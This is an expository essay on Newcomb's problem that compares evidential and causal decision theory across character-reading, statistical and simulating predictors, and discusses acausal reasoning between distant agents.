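# Newcomb's problem, prediction by simulation, and acausal reasoning between distant agents

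## Predictors, policies and the two standard decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that asks how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would one-box. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what she should do, with no consensus in sight, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

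A predictor is anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the choice or independently of it. It could be a psychologist, a brain scanner, or a computer running a copy of someone else's program. Newcomb's problem is odd because the agent's choice is correlated with a fact she cannot affect, but such correlations can also arise in other situations. Two agents who reason alike can each learn something about the other from her own decision, even if they are in separate rooms or separate galaxies. Some philosophers and AI researchers have concluded that civilisations that can never meet might still cooperate, trade or threaten one another. Judging those ideas requires a few technical concepts.

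### Expected utility

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are her two *acts*, the options she can take up now. How strongly she believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1, is her *credence* in it, and how much she wants an outcome, expressed as a number, is its *utility*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these figures:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
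| Study | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

The credences here are *conditional probabilities*. The probability of passing given that she studies, written P(pass | study), is the probability that she studies and passes, divided by the probability that she studies. To get the *expected utility* of an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act and adds the results. Studying comes to 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1. Not studying comes to 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study, though the difference is small.

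*Dominance* reasoning fails here because studying changes how likely she is to pass. It recommends an act that does better than the alternative in every column, and not studying does better whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). The argument for two-boxing has the same form, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether it fails there too.

### The evidential and the causal formula

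Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the student's calculation into a general rule. The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and u(o) is the utility of each. An agent following EDT picks the act with the highest V. Put loosely, she picks the act that she would be happiest to learn she had done, because P(o | a) measures how strongly the act indicates the outcome, whatever the reason for the connection.

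Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the sum and changes the probability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the classic version in 1978, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis six years before, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. Their formula is

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · u(o),

where "a □→ o" abbreviates "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would come about". Gibbard and Harper used V for how welcome the news of an act would be and U for how well the act serves the agent's goals.

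For the exam, the two formulas give the same answer, provided that the figures 0.9 and 0.2 describe what studying does. Suppose instead that the exam is an aptitude test on which studying makes no difference, but diligent people tend both to study and to pass, because whatever made them diligent also made them good at the test. The student's conditional probabilities can stay the same, so V is still 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, and under EDT she should study. But if she thinks there is an even chance that she will study, her overall credence in passing is 0.55. Since nothing she does tonight will change her result, the probability that she would pass if she studied and the probability that she would pass if she didn't are both 0.55 as well. U is then −3.05 for studying and 1.85 for not studying, so under CDT she should take the evening off.

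Lewis reached the same verdicts by another route. He had the agent list her *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. In the original exam there are three worth considering: she would pass either way (credence 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), and she would fail either way (0.1). Lewis's rule is

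U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(a and K),

with the sum running over the hypotheses *K*. Studying scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8), which is 0.1 again. In the aptitude test the middle hypothesis drops out, the other two get 0.55 and 0.45, and the figures match the ones above. The important feature is that the weights P(K) stay the same whichever act she is evaluating. Choosing to study may be a sign that one hypothesis is true, and CDT gives that sign no weight.

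The two causal formulas don't always coincide. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that they do if, roughly, there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to, and each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. The first condition can fail when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would have landed had the agent taken the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get probability zero, so Gibbard and Harper's formula rates a certain loss as no worse than declining. Lewis's version avoids this because his hypotheses can specify the chance of each outcome. This difference doesn't affect any of the disagreements between CDT and EDT, so either formula will do for the cases ahead.

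EDT and CDT agree when the only events that correlate with an act are the events it causes, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory*. If studying correlates with passing only because it helps, then learning that a student studied raises the probability that she passes by the same amount as making her study would, so the two theories agree on whether she should study. Most everyday decisions are close enough to this that the choice of theory doesn't matter. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, granted that EDT works when the causal relations suit it, but thought that otherwise it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

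Defenders of EDT can argue that conditional probability has an exact definition, while philosophers still disagree about what a cause is, so it would be convenient if a theory of rational choice could do without causation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that on a standard account of utility, due to Richard Jeffrey, V(a) is how desirable the act is to the agent, so a follower of CDT must sometimes knowingly choose the less desirable of two acts. Newcomb's problem matters to philosophers largely as a test of which theory is correct, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats it that way.

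### Acts and policies

So far the student has been choosing an act. She could instead choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Suppose a friend will tell her tonight whether the paper is hard or easy. With two possible messages and two possible acts, she has four policies: always study, never study, study only if the paper is hard, or study only if it is easy. She will hear only one message, so she will carry out only half of her policy.

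The unused half ordinarily makes no difference to her, but it can when a predictor is involved. For example, the teacher might know her well and decide whether to set a hard paper by working out what she would do on hearing that it was hard. Even if the student never hears this, how she would respond has already affected which exam she gets. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives this as the reason for a policy-based theory, since predictors and simulators respond to how an agent *would* act in a given situation.

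A policy can also include chance, such as studying with probability 0.7. A predictor that simulates the agent once gets only one sample, either study or don't study. But a predictor with access to the agent's source code could presumably calculate the 0.7 directly, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out, and could then reward or punish the randomising itself. Descriptions of these problems often don't specify the kind of predictor.

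### How a choice can go with an event it does not cause

**A common cause.** In the aptitude test, one trait leads both to studying and to passing. The better-known example comes from the tobacco industry, which in the 1950s promoted the idea that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. If that had been true, smoking would have been a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. Once the agent knows whether the common cause is present, her act may give her no further evidence about the outcome. A student who already knows how diligent she is, for example, learns nothing more about her result from the fact that she sits down to study. Statisticians say that the common cause *screens off* the correlation. Some defenders of EDT argue from this that realistic cases of this kind don't threaten their theory, since people can usually notice their own desires and inclinations.

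**A model of the agent.** Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist has watched two hundred people decide whether to accept a thousand dollars, and has correctly forecast all but one. He might do it by knowing about a gene that fixes the choice, in which case the gene is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. Or he might work through the person's reasoning, so that something in the predictor follows the same steps as the chooser. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that this could take the form of a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. An imperfect model weakens the link between forecast and choice but does not remove it. A gene does not represent anyone's deliberation, and whether that difference should matter to the chooser is one of the main points in dispute.

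Two runs of the same computation can be correlated without either machine modelling the other. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) describes Mayan engineers and Song-dynasty Chinese cartographers who, with no contact between them, each build a calculating machine and set it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer who hasn't done the multiplication gives even odds that the third digit of the answer is odd. Then she sees that the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit. If both machines work, the probability that the Mayan machine shows an even one is now practically zero.

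An ordinary causal diagram gives the wrong answer. With no link between the machines, it leaves the probability at one half. Altair then tries adding a shared physical cause behind the two machines' construction, but this doesn't help. Once the observer has inspected both machines and knows that each multiplies correctly, the shared history is screened off, and the outputs are again independent in the diagram. The product itself connects the outputs, because it is the same number in China and in Yucatán. Altair's remedy, taken from earlier work by Yudkowsky, is to add a node for the unknown result of the calculation, with arrows to both outputs.

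I​t is a good argument about belief. Anyone who is uncertain about a piece of arithmetic should expect two sound calculators to match, however far apart they are. It doesn't follow that an agent who is herself one of the "calculators" should deliberate as though the other's output were up to her. A defender of CDT can accept every step about the machines and still hold the distant output fixed while choosing, because her act does not cause it. (Yudkowsky and Soares reject that last move, and functional decision theory is what they put in its place.)

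Real cases can combine all of these. Identical twins who make the same choice share genes and an upbringing, may have accurate pictures of each other, and may reason in the same way.

### What "acausal" means

An acausal dependence is a link between an agent's choice and another event that does not run through any effect of the choice. None of the cases require influence on the past, though the word "acausal" can suggest it. Barnett's psychologist, for example, forecast on a Friday what a person would choose the following Monday. He used only facts about the world up to Friday, and some of those facts also shaped the person's choice.

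If someone seized the chooser's hand on Monday and forced her to make the other choice, in a way no one could have foreseen, backward causation would make Friday's forecast different, whereas an ordinary predictor's forecast would stay the same and be wrong. Many versions of CDT define the effects of an act in a similar way, as whatever changes afterwards when the act is set from outside and everything before it is left alone. EDT involves no backward influence either. The chooser treats her act as evidence about the past, much as wet pavement is evidence of earlier rain.

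### Agents who can never meet

Distant regions of space can be isolated more permanently than two people in separate rooms. No signal travels faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light sent now from one region will never reach another that is far enough away. Astronomers still receive old light from galaxies that a message sent from Earth today would never reach. Inhabitants of two such regions cannot negotiate, check whether the other side kept a promise, or punish it for cheating. Any link between their choices from now on must be one of the three kinds of dependence above.

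That much is standard cosmology, but several of the later cases also assume that other agents exist elsewhere and that some of them think in relevantly similar ways. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) cites the physicist Max Tegmark and argues that there is "probably" a large or infinite universe with vast numbers of civilisations in causally disconnected regions. Treutlein reasons that, with so many civilisations, some agents are likely to be so similar to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs.

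This is a cosmological hypothesis, and it can't be tested directly because the regions in question are beyond what we can observe. An infinite universe would not be enough for the argument to work, since it might contain only one inhabited planet. The conditions that produce life also have to recur, and some of the resulting minds have to make decisions in a way that resembles how humans do, which is a much narrower requirement than intelligence. Newcomb's problem itself requires only a chooser and one good predictor.

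## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads character

Nozick's 1969 paper gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) assumes a record of 90% for its calculations. Nozick also left the method of prediction open. In an essay that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974, Nozick suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. Such a predictor works from evidence about the chooser, as a doctor or a good poker player might, and doesn't need to run a copy of her.

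### Two ways of doing the sum

Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. EDT then gives

V(one box) = 1,000,000R

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

A one-boxer gets the million when the predictor is right. Someone who takes both boxes is sure of the thousand, and gets the million as well only if the predictor has made a mistake. At R = 0.9 the values are 900,000 and 101,000, so EDT recommends one box by a wide margin. The two are equal at R = 0.5005, which means that a predictor barely better than a coin is enough. (The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of a million, it would be 0.55.)

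Nozick presumed that at R = 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, doubts this in *When to take one box, when to take two*, and thinks many people would still take one. Taking one box still has the higher expected value at R = 0.6, $600,000 against $401,000 for taking both. Anyone who would take one box at R = 0.99 but both at R = 0.6 must therefore have a reason other than the expected value in dollars.

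The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already finished its work.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates. Calculating expected utility with CDT gives the same result. If the chooser's credence that the million is there is c, then U is 1,000,000c for one box and 1,000,000c + 1,000 for both, so the difference is $1,000 for any c. Nozick asked readers to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box from the far side. The friend would want the chooser to take both boxes, whatever he saw.

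But dominance depends on how one draws the table. With "forecast right" and "forecast wrong" as the columns, taking both boxes pays $1,000 or $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000 or nothing, so neither choice is better in both columns. Many readers of Gardner's column therefore argued that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the choice leaves the probabilities of the columns unchanged, and that in the first table it changes them.

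Nozick had considered this restriction in 1969 and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. T had neither. The son would somewhat prefer being an academic to playing professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this "perfectly wild", because the son's choice can't alter who his father was. He concluded that dominance fails only if the act *affects* which column is true.

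He also gave a warning that applies to most of the later debate. A clear case that resembles a hard one doesn't settle the hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to choose differently in it. Anyone who argues from the clear case has to explain why the hard case seems less clear, and that explanation must not provide such a reason.

### The smoking lesion

The usual example of this kind is the tobacco industry's story, with a lesion in place of the gene. Susan believes the story and would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Under CDT, she should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. According to Neal, nobody disputes that she should smoke, not even Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and one-boxing.

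The standard response on behalf of EDT is the *tickle defence*, on which Susan's craving (the "tickle") screens off smoking from the lesion. Suppose 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. Once Susan notices her craving, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 after she lights a cigarette. Smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits it.

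Ellery Eells generalised this in a 1982 book. In Spohn's reconstruction of the argument, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), any common cause has to work through the beliefs and desires that lead to the act, so a person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the common cause from what she does. But the argument applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to smoking, and Eells accepted that a follower of EDT should take both boxes.

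Ahmed applies the tickle defence more narrowly. He argues that if Susan can feel the tickle, EDT and CDT agree about what she should do, so her case is no evidence against either. He doesn't think the same reasoning removes the conflict between the theories when two people share a way of deliberating. A person may know all her inclinations at the outset and still not know where her reasoning will lead until she decides.

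Neal tries to build a smoking case without a tickle by having the lesion affect the smoker's *decision rule*. Suppose people once wrongly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer, and some smoked while others abstained. Researchers later found that the correlation had become real. A randomized trial showed that smoking did no harm, and interviews revealed no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The only remaining explanation is that the lesion both causes cancer and inclines people to decide as CDT prescribes.

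Ahmed and Eells both considered this possibility and dismissed it. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. The two theories agree for those people, so a difference in decision rules couldn't be what made them smoke. In Neal's story, however, everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells held that a lesion can't influence which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal replies that intelligent people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be making some mistake, and a lesion could make a particular mistake more likely.

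If the story is coherent, Susan's decision is now the only sign she has of the lesion, so she should abstain according to EDT but still smoke according to CDT. Neal would smoke. He asks how anyone who abstains here could justify smoking when the lesion works through desire. An evidentialist can answer that in the original case Susan has already learned the bad news from her craving, whereas here she has not learned it before she decides. Neal suspects that the tickle defence is a rationalisation and that people approve of smoking because they think causally. That may well be true of most people, but EDT only needs to give the right verdict, which it does in the original case.

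### A predictor built from statistics

Ahmed called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez challenged its defenders to describe a case in full and explain how the chooser could come to have the required beliefs. Neal answers with a predictor that sorts people into categories.

Suppose that 80% of the population belong to group A, where 5% of people would take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% would. A predictor that predicts the majority choice in each group is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it has to randomise, predicting one box for everyone in B and, with probability 0.139, for each person in A. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree. Real groups could be defined by a combination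 of birthplace, education, height and brain volume. These traits don't have to cause anyone's choice as long as they correlate with it.

Finding out how each group behaves is harder, because people may choose differently with real money than they say they would in a questionnaire. Neal's experimenter therefore has to lie to a first sample, telling them that the predictor is, say, 80% accurate and backing this up with fake testimonials. She then watches what they choose. If she couldn't have predicted their choices with 80% accuracy, she tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until she can achieve the accuracy she advertises. She can then tell later participants the figure truthfully.

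There is a little evidence that a predictor could work this way. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir ran an experiment with a fake prediction program, and afterwards found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. They chose the rule after seeing the decisions of the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new people. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts, and in that case he would take one box.

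Even with an accurate predictor, EDT recommends taking one box only if the chooser sees herself as typical, so that the predictor's accuracy rate for people in general applies to her. Neal takes an example from a paper by Viger and colleagues, in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes and takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. She knew that philosophy students nearly always take both, so she could have worked out that the box was empty before she chose. Her choice gave her no new evidence about the box, so EDT would also have recommended taking the thousand.

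The figures for A and B show the same effect. If a participant who doesn't know her group takes one box, she should become more confident that she is in B, because 73% of one-boxers are. Her probability for the million is then 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.139, or about 0.77, which matches the predictor's accuracy. EDT values one box at about 770,000 and both at about 231,000. If she learns that she is in A, the probability of the million is 0.139 whatever she does, so one box is worth 139,000 and both are worth 140,000. In B the figures are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. Once she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

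People always know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. A participant might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever to her, and doubt that a prediction based on her height and schooling could have allowed for it. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, but someone who knows that she has a trait shared by only a fifth of participants should put its accuracy in her own case at 56%. Neal counts a large gap between the two figures as a departure from a proper Newcomb problem. But the theories still disagree at 56%, which is high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. The experimenter can narrow the gap by keeping the categories secret or by using traits that people can't observe in themselves, such as gene variants.

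### One forecast for everybody

In Neal's *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates the proportion q of a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto, who would take one box, instead of forecasting each person's choice. If q is more than half, the predictor puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn only that q is either R or 1 − R, for example 80% or 20%.

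A participant who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and who regards herself as a typical Torontonian, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If q is 0.8, the probability that she takes one box is 0.8, and if q is 0.2, it is 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that q is 0.8 given that she takes one box is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same reasoning shows that if she takes both, the box is empty with probability 0.8. These are the conditional probabilities of an ordinary Newcomb problem with R = 0.8, so EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of 800,000, compared with 201,000 for taking both.

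One-boxing has much less intuitive appeal here. Whether participants find the million depends on how a sample of strangers behaved, and everyone's opaque box has the same contents. If Toronto's opaque boxes contain the million, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If the boxes are empty, one-boxers leave with nothing and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers in the city always get $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the one-boxers' usual taunt, "why ain'cha rich?", has no force there.

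An evidentialist can answer by considering many cities of equal size, half with q at 0.8 and half with q at 0.2. Four-fifths of all one-boxers live in the generous cities, so one-boxers average $800,000, while two-boxers average $201,000. These are EDT's figures again. They are accurate averages, but they arise because one-boxers tend to live where the money is, and a participant can't move to another city by taking one box.

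The same analysis applies to the category-based predictor. Inside group A, one-boxers and two-boxers have the same 13.9% chance of the million, so two-boxers do $1,000 better on average. Inside B, everyone gets the million, and two-boxers again get $1,000 more. One-boxers do better on average across the whole population only because a larger share of them belong to B. The problem therefore amounts to two impersonal problems, with a chooser who doesn't know which one she is in. This seems to me the best support for Neal's claim that the impersonal case is a fair guide to the standard one, at least when the predictor uses categories.

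### Whether ignorance of the group matters

Neal concludes that the chooser should take both boxes. In a real case, her choice and the forecast would be connected through many shared influences. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, cooking, relatives and reading. Any of these might shape how someone approaches the choice, and the predictor might be using church registers or library records. If the chooser knew exactly how these influences linked her choice to the forecast, Neal thinks, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of links, she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real.

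He also explains why people resist the conclusion. Shafir and Tversky found that some players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know what the other player had done, even though they would have defected if they had known, whatever the other player had done. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking". The smoking lesion problem has one simple cause, which is easy to picture as present or absent, but the town has too many influences to picture. This is the kind of explanation Nozick asked for, because vagueness about the causes gives no obvious reason to choose differently.

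Ahmed would reject the last step of the argument. He was replying to John Pollock, who imagined a predictor that relies on a single gene and a chooser who can take a test for it. Pollock argued that since she would take both boxes after either result, she should take both without the test. Ahmed thinks these are different problems, because her act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns the result. In his view, assuming that this difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

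I think Ahmed is right about the logic. Neal's step from "best given each set of causal links" to "best" is the dominance argument again, with columns in the decision table that describe the history of the box in more detail. Readers of Gardner who refused to apply dominance when the table's columns are correlated with the act could refuse here for the same reason. Neal adds a concrete mechanism, which makes it harder to believe that the correlation is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

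EDT also has awkward implications for whether to take the test. Suppose that a participant in the A and B example gets an unexpected offer to learn her group for free, and that accepting would reveal nothing about which group it is. If she accepts, she will take both boxes. The predictor forecasts one box for about 31% of people overall, so under EDT accepting is worth about $312,000 to her, while declining and taking one box is worth $770,000. She should therefore turn down the free information, and even pay a good deal to avoid it. Neal makes a similar complaint about the lesion that affects decision rules, but he thinks that under EDT Susan should *pay* to be tested and then smoke whatever the result. That follows only if asking for the test is itself a sign of good health. A follower of CDT avoids this problem because she would smoke, or take both boxes, in any case.

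Some people with evidentialist sympathies would two-box against a statistician. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, recommends one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and sides with the two-boxers in more realistic ones. He begins with an apparent inconsistency in the views of David Lewis, a firm two-boxer. Lewis held that our credences should normally follow the objective chances, but made an exception for someone with a trustworthy crystal ball. If the ball shows a fair coin landing heads, she should bet on heads even though the chance is one half. Price then considers a ball whose information depends on what she does, and argues that if Lewis followed it, he would be choosing as EDT recommends.

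Price's remedy is to tie the concept of causation to the credences that guide choice. If a chooser ought to treat her act as settling what is in the box, then causation itself is strange in that case. Price expects the objection that this only changes the labels, and two-boxers will probably press it, since renaming the connection doesn't change what is in the box. The dispute hardly matters for a predictor that uses church registers. Nothing about that predictor is supernatural, so Price would presumably take both boxes, as Neal does.

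### A causal argument for taking one box

Spohn, a two-boxer since 1976, later switched to one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had come to see the two-boxers' usual complaint, that the game rewards irrationality, as self-pitying. His argument separates the *act* of reaching for a box from the *decision* behind it, meaning the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. The act comes after the forecast and can't influence it, but the decision might come before the forecast and could then be a cause of both the forecast and the act.

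Spohn explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she can foresee this, it seems she can't sincerely intend to. Spohn thinks she can. If she makes up her mind before midnight and refuses to reconsider, her decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and the money is worth a few hours' illness. In his treatment of Newcomb's problem, the decision to take one box likewise causes both the forecast and the act.

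A variation on the smoking story shows how Spohn differs from Eells. Suppose there is no gene, and the *desire* to smoke itself causes cancer. It would then be rational not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. In the ordinary version, Spohn still recommends smoking to someone with the gene, so he isn't relying on evidence in the way EDT does.

A person in Newcomb's problem may never have heard of the boxes until after the predictor has filled them. To address this difficulty, Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa already have a settled view on whether there are any. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that Spohn's answer conflicts with the fact that people reconsider and change their minds.

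Even if Spohn is right about standing commitments, it matters how the predictor gets its information. A scanner that detected a person's commitment to one-boxing would fit his account, because the commitment would then help to cause the forecast. Neal's statistician never observes the commitment. She records height, schooling and birthplace, none of which the commitment caused, and combines them with other people's choices. In the impersonal version she doesn't examine the chooser at all. A follower of CDT who accepts Spohn's argument should therefore take one box when facing the scanner and both when facing the statistician.

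## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the chooser

Suppose the predictor scans the chooser's brain, runs a detailed simulation of her deliberating in front of two simulated boxes, and puts the million in the real opaque box only if the simulated chooser takes just the opaque one. The simulated chooser has the same memories and sees what looks like the same room, so neither chooser can tell from her experience which of the two she is.

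Several people noticed independently that this changes what CDT recommends. Neal wrote a paper about it in the 1980s, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He set out the argument again in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his own version in a blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), and returned to it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013).

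### The causal argument for one box

If the chooser is the simulation, she decides before the predictor fills the real boxes, and her decision causes what goes into them. If she is the original, she decides afterwards and affects only which boxes she carries home. *When to take one box, when to take two* lists what the original receives in each case:

| | She is real; simulation took one | She is real; simulation took both | She is simulated; original takes one | She is simulated; original takes both |
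|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates any longer. The gain depends on whether she is real, but not on what the other chooser does, so at even odds the sum is short:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500.

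EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of 999,000R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, that is about twice CDT's margin, because CDT counts only what one chooser's decision causes, while EDT also treats the decision as evidence that the other chooser decides the same way. If both take one box, their gains of $499,500 each add up to $999,000, the difference between leaving with a million dollars and leaving with a thousand.

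If Neal is right that only a simulation could predict people almost perfectly, then CDT also recommends taking one box whenever such a predictor could exist. The strong intuition in favour of taking one box against a near-perfect predictor would then be no evidence for EDT.

Some readers suspect that the argument relies on backward causation. When a mathematics student rediscovered the argument in a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, one commenter insisted that a theory which accepted it could no longer be CDT. Neal replied in the thread that the original and the simulation are two people making two decisions, each of which affects only what comes later. The chooser doesn't know which of them she is, but milder ignorance of this kind is common. For example, someone might know that she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

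The possibility of being simulated also weakens the argument from Nozick's friend, who sees into the opaque box from the far side and wants the chooser to take both boxes. According to Neal's 2006 paper, a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. This holds only if the friend might be part of the simulation too. A friend who knew he was real would know that the chooser in front of him was also real, and would still want her to take both.

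### When randomising is best

A predictor with slightly blurred scans might run several simulations, with random variations, and follow the majority. Neal works through the case of three. Suppose that the original and all three simulations take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the original's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). The best value of p is about 0.99983, which yields $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Because a majority vote tolerates one stray two-boxer, each chooser can afford to try for the extra thousand very occasionally.

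CDT arrives at the same p from the chooser's own point of view. She has a one-in-four chance of being the original, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. Otherwise she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from taking one box is

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000.

At p = 0.99983 this is zero, so she has no reason to shift the odds in either direction. Neal thinks the result refutes the idea that the original and her simulations are one person who must always act alike.

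The formula also gives a gain of −$250 at p = 0. A chooser who expects all her simulations to take both boxes knows that her one vote can't change the majority, so under CDT she should take both as well, and she leaves with $1,000. That policy is as stable as the best one, but only eight cents better than the worst. With a single simulation it is no longer stable, because one vote always decides the prediction.

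Randomising helps the chooser only against a predictor that samples her behaviour. Aaronson considers a predictor that instead calculates p, the probability that she takes only one box, and puts the million in the box with that probability. Her expected payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when she always takes one box.

### Whether there is anyone inside the forecast

The argument works only if the chooser might be the predictor's model. Aaronson defends this by noting that the chooser can base her decision on anything. In his example, she recalls a phrase about a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that foresees this must have access to her memories and passing moods. Aaronson calls predicting her choice "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class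 if solving it would make it possible to solve every other problem in the class. He then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so the predictor's model counts as a second you.

A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may involve a small part of the brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then fill the box without simulating anyone, and taking both boxes would be better again.

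Wolfgang's objection limits the argument considerably. Someone who decides on a whim may be hard to forecast without a copy, but a questionnaire would be enough to predict someone who made up her mind years ago. A predictor that needs only modest accuracy can be simpler still. Aaronson reports in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that he wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from the pattern of earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. Nothing in such a program deliberates about boxes, so the chooser has no reason to suspect that she is inside it. CDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses a rough model of this kind.

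If the chooser is a computer program, a predictor could also sometimes prove what she will do from her source code, without running her. Neal (2006) challenges anyone who doubts the need for simulation to suggest another way of making accurate forecasts without backward causation, and a proof meets this challenge for simple programs. It can be as accurate as a simulation without creating anyone who deliberates about which box to take. CDT would then recommend taking one box if the predictor uses a simulation and both if it uses a proof, even though the payoffs are the same. Functional decision theory gives the same recommendation in both cases.

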